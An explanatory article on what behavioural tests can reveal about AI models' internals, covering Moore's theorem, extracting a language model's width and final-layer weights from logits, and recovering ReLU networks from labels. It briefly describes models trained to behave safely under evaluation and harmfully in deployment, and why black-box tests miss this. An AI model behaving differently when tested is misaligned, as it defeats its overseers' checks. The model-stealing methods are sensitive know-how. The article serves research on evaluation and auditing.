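# Inferring the internal structure of AI models from behavioural tests

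## What outside tests can and cannot establish

In a behavioural test, someone gives an AI model one or more inputs and studies its outputs. Companies, regulators and academic researchers mostly use these tests to measure performance, such as how many exam questions a model answers correctly or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Some researchers use them to infer a model's internal organisation from the pattern of its outputs, which is harder.

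Researchers can often study a language model only by testing its behaviour. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and it computes other numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. The companies behind many leading models keep the weights and activations private and offer only a chat window or a programming interface.

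### What a tester can reach, and what there is to find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes its vocabulary from security and software testing. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between, and the paper includes in it any interface that returns the probabilities behind the text as well as the text itself. Other authors draw the lines differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents after the fact, reserves the grey category for people who hold logs, standing instructions and records of tool use, and counts the training data as part of white-box access. For inference from behaviour, the important distinction is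 whether the tester can reach anything besides inputs and outputs. An interface that returns probabilities gives more detailed outputs but does not expose the model's internals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to a trained model. Outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, and a tester can query an AI system repeatedly, which nobody can do with a firm's human recruiters.

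"Internal structure" covers several different things, and evidence about one is seldom evidence about another:

- The dimensions of the network, such as the width of its layers. One language model may pass 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next, another 8,192.
- The procedure that produces an answer. A model that gives the right result for 58 + 67 may add the units and carry a ten, or it may reproduce a sum that occurred in its training text.
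- A world model, meaning information in the model from which one could predict the effects of actions on its environment. A game-playing program might contain a map of which doors lead where, or only a rule for turning left.
- Separable abilities. If reading a word problem and doing the arithmetic depend on different parts of a model, some change should spoil the arithmetic and leave the reading intact.
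- Goals. An agent that books cheap flights may be pursuing low prices or its user's approval, and the difference shows only when the user would rather pay more. (Researchers sometimes plant a known goal in a model, to check whether testers can find it.)

### Describing a test

A test's type is defined by what the tester varies. For a model that does addition, one test might change the wording, from "27 + 35" to "twenty-seven plus thirty-five". Another might keep the numbers at two digits and compare sums that need a carry, like 58 + 36, with sums that don't, like 52 + 36. If the model carries digits, it should make more errors on sums with several carries. If it recalls memorised sums, it should make more errors on sums that are rarer in the training text, whether or not they need a carry.

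Test intensity is how far a test goes along one scale. For addition, the natural scale is the number of digits. Plotting accuracy against the number of digits gives a response curve, which contains more information than any single point on it. For example, two models can both score 99% on three-digit sums even though one model's accuracy collapses at six digits and the other's declines slowly up to forty.

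Test resolution is the finest difference a test can detect. It depends partly on the number of samples. With 100 problems at each length, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a real drop from 95% to 93% would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 problems, the standard error is about 0.2 points and the drop would be clear. Resolution also depends on the spacing of the inputs, since a tester who tries only five and ten digits will not learn that accuracy collapses at six. It depends, too, on what the tester records. An answer of 115 to 58 + 67, instead of 125, looks like a lost carry, but a tester who records only "wrong" loses that evidence.

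*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats the evaluator's resolution, or how fine a difference the evaluator can perceive, as the central limit on evaluation. If the evaluator cannot perceive a difference between two systems, pressing the tested system harder does not help, though using a more discerning evaluator might. The paper also points out that success is stronger evidence about ability than failure. A model that gets forty-digit sums right can do them, but one that gets them wrong may either lack the ability or have an ability that the test did not bring out. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a minimum for a model's abilities, but not a maximum unless the model cooperates.

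### Same outputs, different insides

A sealed box has a button on it and a wire running out of it. Current flows in the wire only while someone holds the button down. The button could simply close a switch, or it could set off a radio transmitter that signals a computer in the next room, which runs a calculation and radios back an instruction to close the circuit. Both designs do the same thing at every press. A tester with a very good clock might notice the delay of the radio link, but a builder could put the same delay into the plain switch. To conclude that the button just closes a switch, the tester has to add an assumption, for instance that nobody has put more machinery in the box than the job needs.

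This problem is severe for programs. The essay *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubble sort, which turn any jumbled list into the same ordered list by quite different steps. It adds that every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that compute it. Mathematicians define a function as a set of input-output pairs, so the function itself does not determine how a machine produces them.

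For any procedure a model is thought to use, the most extreme alternative explanation is a lookup table. Suppose the addition model has answered 10,000 sums correctly. It may be adding, or it may contain a list of exactly those sums with their answers and a short routine that finds the matching row. No finite set of correct answers can rule out a lookup table.

A limit on a program's size can rule out a lookup table. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) starts from the fact that a program for addition has a fixed length however many sums one tries on it, whereas a table has to grow with every new row. Harwood then calculates the smallest possible table. A table that covers *k* tests has 2*k* entries, one for each input and one for each output. The best compression gives frequent entries shorter codes, using log₂(2*k*/*c*) bits for an entry that occurs *c* times. If no entry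 repeats, the whole table takes at least 2*k* × log₂(2*k*) bits, which exceeds one million bits at about 31,400 tests. So if a program known to be one million bits long has correctly answered more tests than that, with no repeated inputs or outputs, it is not a plain lookup table.

For a language model this bound is weak. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each hold 128 billion bits, and a tester would need about two billion correct sums to exceed that. But Harwood's calculation covers the worst case, in which whoever built the table knew the test questions beforehand. If the tester draws the questions at random, a few are enough. There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and a table of two billion rows would cover one pair in fifty billion. Twenty correct answers to random ten-digit sums would practically rule out the plain table, provided that the model has no way to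 answer a sum missing from its table.

Readers of Harwood's post challenged that last proviso because most real programs mix tables with computation. For example, a schoolchild who has memorised the hundred single-digit sums and carries tens from column to column is using a small table inside a procedure, and can add numbers of any length. Harwood accepted the point but replied that such a hybrid has captured something about the function, which a bare list has not. He also agreed that anyone trying to rule out a table at every stage of the program could rely only on the number of different outputs, a much smaller quantity. In any case, the conclusion only rules out a table. A program too short to be a table of the tested sums may still compute some other function that agrees with addition only on the tested sums.

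A program's internal structure is a guide to its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. One commenter doubted that structure matters when two programs give the same outputs. Harwood more or less concedes this for programs that agree on every possible input, but a finite table eventually runs out of entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise argues that whether an AI model's good test score carries over to real use depends on the mechanism that produced it, which the score alone is not enough to identify.

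### Moore's theorem

The American mathematician Edward Moore formalized the problem in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. According to *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996), he was the first to ask what one can conclude about a finite machine's internal condition from experiments on its inputs and outputs. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives an input, and its present state and that input determine its output and next state. (In Moore's version the output depends only on the state, but this doesn't affect what follows.) The experimenter feeds in a finite sequence of inputs and observes the outputs.

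Two machines are distinguishable if some experiment would give different results on them. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines, distinguishable from the first, that would have given the same result. This goes beyond the example of the box with the radio link, which no experiment on the button and the current could distinguish from the switch. These other machines do behave differently from the first, but the experiment ends before the difference appears.

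Suppose two counters each have one button and one lamp. Counter A's lamp flashes on every fourth press, and counter B's on every fifth. After a reset, neither flashes during the first three presses, so a tester needs a fourth to tell them apart. Four presses without a flash rule out counter A, but the device could still be counter B, a counter that flashes on every sixth or every thousandth press, or a box with a broken lamp.

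For machines that always start from the same state, the general proof constructs such a case deliberately. Given any machine and an experiment of 500 inputs, we can build a second machine that contains a copy of the first and a counter. It gives the copy's outputs for 500 steps and a different output at step 501, so the experiment cannot tell the two machines apart, although one more input would reveal the difference. The same construction works against a longer experiment if the counter is set higher.

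The same problem can arise in AI through training. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, that developers can train a language model to behave safely under evaluation and harmfully when some condition of real use appears. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses this case statistically. Suppose a hidden condition changes the model's behaviour and occurs in a fraction ε of test inputs. A tester who runs *m* tests can expect to meet it *m*ε times on average. As long as that number is small, no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk in deployment, where the condition may be common. If the condition occurs in one test prompt per million and the tester runs 10,000 prompts, *m*ε is 0.01, and the tester has a 99% chance of never meeting it.

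Engineers who test software against a specification have long faced the same limitation, since their tests establish something only about the paths they exercise. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws this comparison and adds that the limitation is worse for tests of a model's values, because two models with different values may behave the same way on every input of one kind but differently on another kind. Even testing every input of the first kind would not tell the two models apart.

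### What a limit on size buys

Moore's theorem sets no limit on the size of the rival machine. The second machine in the proof needs enough states to count to 500. If the tester knows that the machine being tested has at most *n* states, there are only finitely many rivals to rule out.

A tester has a box with a button and a lamp, and knows that the box has at most five internal states and that each state always responds to a press in the same way. If the tester presses the button five times and the lamp doesn't flash, it never will. Counting the state before the first press, the box has been in a state six times, so it must have been in at least one state twice. Further presses will only repeat the steps between those two visits, none of which produced a flash. Without the limit of five states, the five presses would not rule out a flash on the sixth.

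Moore's general result is that in a machine with *n* states, some input sequence of length *n* − 1 or less separates any two states that are distinguishable at all. The argument starts by putting two states in the same group if no single input makes them give different outputs. If any states are distinguishable, there are at least two groups. It then considers sequences of two inputs, then three, and splits a group whenever a longer sequence reveals a difference within it. If adding one more input splits no group, no longer sequence will either, because what a longer sequence could reveal depends only on which groups the next states fall into. Each extra input therefore adds at least one group until the splitting stops, so by length *n* − 1 there are *n* groups or the splitting has already stopped. Counter A, with four states, needs the full three presses. If it has just flashed, it will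 stay dark for three presses, and if it is one press further on, it will flash on the third.

The same bound applies when comparing two machines. If each has at most *n* states, the two can be treated as separate parts of a single machine with at most 2*n* states, and any difference between them will show up in some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs. So a tester who can restart a box with at most *n* states at will, and who tries every sequence up to that length, has enough information to predict all its future behaviour. This may take many tests. A box with two buttons and at most 20 states requires sequences of up to 39 presses, and there are about 550 billion sequences of exactly 39.

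Tests can reveal more about a machine if the tester can restart it. Calude and his co-authors report that, in general, no experiment on a single copy of a machine can determine which state it began in. The first input may send two different starting states to the same state, and no later input can then tell them apart. With a language model, the tester can restart by opening a new conversation as often as they like. This assumes that every conversation starts from the same state, which may be false if the provider has updated the model or the system stores notes from one conversation to the next.

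Even a complete record of a machine's behaviour does not fully determine its structure. Calude and colleagues exhibit two ten-state machines that give the same outputs on every input sequence, although neither reproduces the other's transitions between states. The outputs do determine a minimal machine, formed by merging all the states that no input sequence can distinguish. For example, a machine with two states that both output 0 forever looks the same from outside as a machine with one such state. The minimal machine is unique except for the names of its states, so it is identifiable, meaning that no other minimal machine fits the data and the stated assumptions equally well. The actual number of states is not identifiable, and a tester can only say that it is no smaller than the minimal machine's.

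These theorems apply to language models in principle but are of little use in practice. Suppose that a model reads at most 1,000 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Any difference in behaviour between two such models must then show up on an input of no more than 1,000 tokens, but the number of inputs of that length has about 4,700 digits, so only a tiny fraction can be tested. Useful inferences need much stronger restrictions than a cap on size. These usually restrict form, by assuming that the model's last step is a particular kind of calculation, that its accuracy changes smoothly between the tested points, or that its procedure is one of a few on a list.

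Researchers who infer a model's internal structure from its behaviour should say which possible mechanisms they considered, because considering a different set can change the conclusion even when the data stay the same. If the only candidates for the addition model are carrying digits and recalling memorised sums, repeated errors on sums with long chains of carries are good evidence for carrying. But the same errors may also fit a third candidate, in which the model estimates the rough size of the answer and works out the last digit separately.

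## How the detail of the output limits what is learned

Given a photograph, an image classifier may return only the word "dog", or it may return a score for every label it knows. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, set out five levels of detail:

- the most likely label alone
- that label with its probability
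- the few most likely labels with their probabilities
- every label with its probability
- the logits, which are the raw scores that a model computes before it turns them into probabilities

When there are two possible labels, a label carries at most one bit, while a single logit can carry dozens of bits. The same scale applies to language models, with tokens in place of labels. A tester's prior knowledge of the model's form heavily affects how much they can infer at each level.

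### Guessing a network's design from its labels

Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to predict the design of other classifiers from their outputs. They first trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks differed in 12 known attributes, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm, the amount of training data, and whether the network used max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The researchers dropped networks that scored below 98% and added combinations of the rest, for a total of 11,282. They then showed the same 100 images to 5,000 of these networks and trained the classifier to predict the 12 attributes from the 100 outputs. Finally, they tested it on 1,000 networks that were not used to train it.

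| Output recorded for each of the 100 images | Average accuracy over the 12 attributes |
| --- | --- |
| None (chance) | 34.9% |
| Most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits, in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| Probability of every digit | 73.4% |

The digit a network rates most likely reveals almost nothing about it, because nearly all the networks give the same correct answer. A choice among ten digits could carry up to 3.3 bits, but if a network is right 98% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each answer carries only about 0.2 bits. The digit rated least likely is an equally short output, but it can reveal more because training doesn't specify which digit that should be, so the networks are free to differ.

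A well-chosen input can make up for a coarse output. Oh and colleagues also constructed a single image that networks with max-pooling tend to label "1" and networks without it "0". From that one label, they could tell with 94.8% accuracy whether a network used max-pooling, compared with 58.8% from the labels it gave 100 ordinary images and 94.9% from its full probabilities for 100 such images. The researchers needed white-box access to their own training networks to construct the image, but only black-box access to the network under test.

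Accuracy fell when the hidden network was unlike those in the training collection. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is the accuracy on familiar networks, the second classifier scored 87.5 when it was trained on networks with two or three convolutional layers (layers that scan the image patch by patch) and tested on networks with four. It scored 64.2 when both the training algorithm and the batch size, the number of images processed per weight update, were unfamiliar. These scores seem to be based on full probabilities. They exclude the unfamiliar attributes themselves, because a classifier trained only on networks with two or three layers cannot output "four" and can only pick the closest design in its collection.

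### What generated text reveals

A chat window usually shows text without probabilities. At each step the language model assigns a probability to every token, and a separate decoding algorithm picks one. Some decoding algorithms always take the most likely token, some draw at random from the top few, and some first sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature.

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) inferred the type of decoding algorithm and its settings from the text it produced. For four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, this cost between $0.80 and $40. The researchers ran their own decoding algorithms on these models instead of targeting a company's deployed product, and they relied on the model's own probabilities for at least the two most likely tokens.

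A tester needs a model's original probabilities to work out its sampling temperature from the text it produces. Suppose a model gives "tea" four times the probability of "coffee". A temperature of *t* raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio, and "tea" appears sixteen times as often as "coffee". A tester who knows the original ratio and counts sixteen to one in the text can work out the temperature. Without the original ratio, the tester can't distinguish this model from one that gives "tea" sixteen times the probability of "coffee" and runs at a temperature of 1.

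### The width of a language model from its logits

With full logits, a tester can measure a language model's width almost exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* for models that OpenAI was selling at the time. Their argument depends only on the model's last step. The model condenses the prompt into a hidden vector **g** of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width, and multiplies it by a matrix **W** that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the logits are **z** = **Wg**. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in the LLaMA models.

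Take a toy model with five tokens and *h* = 2, whose matrix turns the hidden vector (*a*, *b*) into the logits (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* − *b*, 3*b* − *a*). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (invisible to the tester) | Logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 5 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, 0 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5, 10 |

Each logit for prompt C equals twice the corresponding logit for A plus the one for B. The logits for any other prompt will also be some multiple of A's plus some multiple of B's, because every hidden vector is such a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Five unrelated scores would not generally follow this pattern. A list of five logits is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points this model can produce lie on a single plane. The tester can therefore conclude that the logits come from two underlying numbers without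 seeing a hidden vector.

In general, the tester places the logits from *n* prompts in the columns of a matrix **Q**. Then **Q** = **WH**, where the columns of **H** are the hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of **Q** is at most *h*, and it equals *h* if **W** and **H** both have rank *h*. If all the prompts produced multiples of (1, 2), the tester would find a rank of 1 and underestimate the width. The tester also needs at least *h* prompts, and more than *h* to see the rank stop rising. The output must also be detailed enough, since the rank cannot exceed five if the tester sees only the logits of the same five tokens.

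Computers round their numbers, so in practice no list of logits is an exact combination of others. The researchers therefore calculated the singular values of **Q**, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looked for the sharpest relative drop between one value and the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with the number of prompts until it reached about 2,048, and then stopped. The method worked nearly as well on other open models:

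| Model | Actual width | Measured width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

To explain the result for GPT-2 Small, Carlini and colleagues examined its hidden vectors directly over 10,000 queries. At the default numerical precision, the vectors varied in only 757 directions. At higher precision, all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. The test measured the number of dimensions that the model noticeably uses, which may be smaller than the number its designers gave it.

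With OpenAI's permission, the researchers measured the widths of its ada and babbage models as 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI had never confirmed these widths before, but it then confirmed both figures. The researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they withheld at OpenAI's request. Wider models often have more weights, so width gives a rough idea of a model's size.

The same logits can also reveal which normalization step a model applies to the hidden vector before the final multiplication. Many language models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's own average, removing one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector, which restores that dimension. Others use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average. If the tester subtracts the mean of all the logit lists from each list, the fixed vector cancels out. The measured rank then falls by one in a model with LayerNorm and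 stays the same in a model with RMSNorm. The rank fell by one in both ada and babbage.

### Why the matrix itself stays hidden

Even a tester who knows *h* cannot identify **W** from logits, however many they collect, because different matrices can produce the same logits. In the toy model, halving every entry of **W** and doubling every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged. More generally, for any invertible *h* × *h* matrix **S**, applying **WS**⁻¹ to **Sg** gives the same result as applying **W** to the hidden vector **g**. Real language models rescale their hidden vectors to a standard length, which rules out doubling but not rotation, since rotation preserves length. Carlini and colleagues prove that one can rotate the hidden vectors, adjust the weights of the other layers to match, and obtain a different **W** with identical outputs.

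Their practical method recovered **W** up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. This cost less than $20 for ada and babbage together, and the result closely matched the real weights once they had corrected for that matrix. The ambiguity does not affect relations between tokens. In the toy model, the fourth logit is always twice the first minus the second, whatever coordinates the hidden vector uses.

After the researchers reported the method, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. A provider could also mislead the tester. One defence the paper proposes is to add extra columns to **W** after training and feed them small random numbers. This made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide with little effect on its predictions. Inferring width from rank therefore assumes that the provider has not altered the last step to defeat the method.

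### Rank across whole continuations

The rank argument can extend from the next token to entire continuations. Suppose a text generator has two hidden states, "formal" and "casual", and after a given opening it has, say, a 70% chance of being in the formal state. The probability of any continuation is then 0.7 times its probability from the formal state plus 0.3 times its probability from the casual state. In a table with a column for each opening and a row for each continuation, every column is therefore a mixture of the same two columns, which hold the continuation probabilities from each state, and the table has a rank of at most 2.

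Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that a tester can learn any generator whose table has low rank. The tester chooses openings and sees only randomly sampled continuations, not their probabilities. The number of queries grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. The algorithm finds a few reference openings at each length and expresses every other opening as a combination of them. A correction at each step controls small errors that would otherwise multiply from one token to the next.

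This is a theorem, not an experiment on a commercial model, and real language models may not satisfy its assumption. But Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found something similar in a wide range of modern models. Their tables of logits over many prompts and responses had low approximate rank. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

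According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a language model with low logit rank is essentially equivalent to a much simpler model that updates a hidden vector using a linear rule set by the latest token. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not compute their outputs that way. A tester who learns the simpler model can therefore predict the transformer's outputs well, but does not learn how its layers produce them.

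### Finding neurons by their kinks

For small networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, precise numerical outputs can reveal nearly everything about the network's internal structure. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, written ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). The network's output changes linearly with its input until a neuron switches on or off, when the slope changes abruptly.

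Suppose a network with one input and two neurons computes *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 1) + 2 ReLU(*x* − 3). A tester who increases *x* from 0 to 5 in steps of 1 gets the outputs 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8. At each interior point, the tester then calculates *f*(*x* + 1) + *f*(*x* − 1) − 2*f*(*x*), which is zero when the three points lie on a straight line. The results at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0, 2 and 0. The two nonzero values show that one neuron switches on at *x* = 1 with an output weight of 1, and the other at *x* = 3 with a weight of 2.

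With a step of 5, the tester misses one of the neurons. At *x* = −5, 0, 5 and 10 the outputs are 0, 0, 8 and 23, and a single neuron, 3 ReLU(*x* − 7/3), gives the same four numbers. The two networks differ only between 1 and 3, where the tester took no samples. At *x* = 2, the real network outputs 1 and the single-neuron network outputs 0. Rounding can also hide neurons. If a neuron changes the slope by only 0.001, a tester who sees outputs to two decimal places will miss it unless the sweep continues well past the kink.

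When the network has several inputs, the tester sweeps through the same kink in different directions. If the neuron's weighted sum is 2*x* + 6*y* − 3, the change of slope is three times as large along *y* as along *x*, which gives the ratio of the two weights. A diagonal sweep shows whether the weights have the same sign, because the effects of same-sign weights add instead of partly cancelling. Once the tester knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat the second layer as if it were the first. They repeat this for each later layer.

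A kink doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. For every *x*, ReLU(*x* − 1) = ReLU(1 − *x*) + (*x* − 1), so a neuron that switches on at 1 has the same kink as one that switches off there, and the rest of the network may supply the linear term *x* − 1. Finding the active side takes extra work, which researchers call sign recovery. No behavioural test can determine a neuron's scale, because 2 ReLU(*x* − 3) and ReLU(2*x* − 6) are the same function.

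Most of this research assumed that the tester already knew the number of layers and the width of each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered these as well. One of their methods guesses larger and larger widths for a layer. If a layer has three neurons and the tester guesses five, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly two zeros, because the two extra neurons contribute nothing. The researchers tested the whole procedure on a range of ReLU networks and obtained working copies.

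### From kinks to labels alone

A tester who sees only labels cannot measure a slope directly, but may still be able to work it out from the boundary between labels, using more queries than numerical outputs would require. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and returns "dog" when *y* is greater than the function *f*(*x*) above and "car" otherwise. The boundary between the two labels is then the graph of *f*, with bends at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3. To find its height at *x* = 2, the tester varies *y*, halving the remaining interval with each query. If the height lies between 0 and 2, twenty-one labels locate it to within about a millionth.

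*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first method to recover ReLU networks from labels alone, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues then reduced this to polynomial time by following bends in the decision boundary. They reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a network with 832 hidden neurons that sorted small photographs into ten classes.

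According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the 2024 paper's sign-recovery experiments on trained networks used white-box access for steps that a real tester would have to carry out from labels. A later version of the 2024 paper included a fully black-box demonstration, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

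The same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, had found a deeper obstacle a year earlier. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that trained networks contain neurons that almost never switch between active and inactive, and that the number of queries needed to catch one switching can grow exponentially with depth. For example, ReLU(*x* + 1000) is always active for inputs between 0 and 10, so it produces no kink there. If the tester ignores such a neuron, the errors carry over into every later layer. The researchers proposed inferring the neuron's effect from neurons in the next layer. The resulting copy may have different weights, but it gives the same outputs as long as the neuron stays in its usual state.

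Ito and colleagues used this technique and a new way to recover signs to carry out what they believe is the first fully black-box recovery of trained deep ReLU networks from labels. Their sign test compares the direction of the boundary on the two sides of a bend, since a neuron can influence the boundary only on the side where it is active. About 50 bends are usually enough to determine the sign. The networks had 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs. These inputs were random noise, not images, so the figure measures general agreement more than agreement on the networks' intended task. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also improves sign recovery from the direction of the boundary, so testers may well become able to recover larger networks from labels.

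None of this carries over to large language models, for reasons that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues list. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a tester cannot sweep along a line between two inputs, as they can by changing a pixel's brightness in tiny steps. Language models mostly use smoother functions that lack ReLU's sharp kinks. They also contain components that the existing methods cannot handle, such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way, and their interfaces return numbers of limited precision, if they return numbers at all. The logit-rank argument avoids these problems because it needs only the last step to be a matrix multiplication, but for the same reason it applies only to that step. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the layer before.

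### How scoring can create a jump

All-or-nothing scoring discards detail that the model has supplied, since a ten-digit answer with one wrong digit counts the same as no answer.

This matters for the debate about emergent abilities, which seem to be absent from smaller language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. This might suggest that the larger model has acquired a new internal procedure. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. In their examples, exact-match accuracy jumped, while finer measures, such as the probability the model gave each correct token, improved smoothly.

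If a model must produce ten digits and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

As the left-hand column rises in equal steps, the right-hand column stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy per digit is more likely than not to get every answer wrong, and would then look no better than a model with no ability at the task.

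Some sudden improvements remain even when a finer score is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at successive stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer. On a four-choice question, a model that gives 25% to each choice has a Brier score of 0.75, and one that gives 40% to the correct choice and 20% to each of the others has 0.48. A tester who records only the top choice may see no difference between 40% and 99%. All three measures began to improve only after the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level, so coarse scoring cannot fully explain the pattern.

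Researchers also disagree about whether the finer measure is the right one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises steadily under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) replies in effect that the answer depends on what mastery of the task means. A bank transfer fails if only nine of the ten digits in the account number are correct, so the jump is real for someone deciding whether to use the model. The digit-by-digit record is still better evidence of the model's internal procedure, because the jump in the table above requires no new procedure.

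A smooth curve can also result from sudden changes inside the model. If a model learns each of 1,000 facts suddenly, but at different points in training, its average score on 1,000 questions about those facts will still rise smoothly. To see the sudden changes, the tester has to keep the results for each question.

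## Types of test that separate one mechanism from another

A test can separate two mechanisms only if it includes an input on which they would give different outputs. Carrying digits and recalling memorised sums both give 88 for 52 + 36, so a correct answer to that sum doesn't favour either mechanism. Researchers have several ways to change an input so that particular mechanisms would give different outputs.

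### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one feature, such as the openings "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets". A language model that matches the verb to its subject will continue both with "is", because the subject is "key" in both. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will continue the second with "are". Apart from random variation in sampling, only the added "s" can explain a difference in the output. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, the pair can also show whether both nouns influence the verb. If the probability of "is" fell from 95% after the first opening to 70% after the second, that would suggest that the nearest noun influences the verb but does not decide it alone.

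Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, used pairs of problems to test whether models work from a problem's conditions or retrieve a familiar solution method. In one original problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model must work out when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. The researchers excluded pairs that differed only in their numbers, because a model can put new numbers into a memorised method. On 158 pairs of text problems, OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% on the originals to 30% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. Scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points across all the models.

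A model that reasons well could still fail the altered problems if it assumed the change was a typo and answered the question it thought the user meant. To check this, Yan and colleagues added a note saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal wording. With the note, o1 scored 41% on the altered problems, but the average drop from the original problems only shrank to 47 points, so this assumption explains little of the drop. The note also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. The researchers noticed that models given the note often became too strict about wording, for instance questioning what "fair" means in a question about a fair game.

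The design probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers chose original problems that leading models could already solve, but did not choose the altered ones that way. Also, 32 of the 158 text problems have no solution, and a model that rarely answers "this cannot be solved" will fail most of them however well it reasons. Those 32 problems can account for at most about 20 of the 52 points, though, so this tendency alone cannot explain the gap.

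### Conflicts between cues

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and its fur, so a correct label does not reveal which one a classifier used. A cue-conflict test pairs the outline of one category with the texture of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, used software that repaints one image in the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories. They started only from pictures that all four of their networks had labelled correctly, so choosing the texture could not simply mean that a network had failed to recognise the shape in the original picture.

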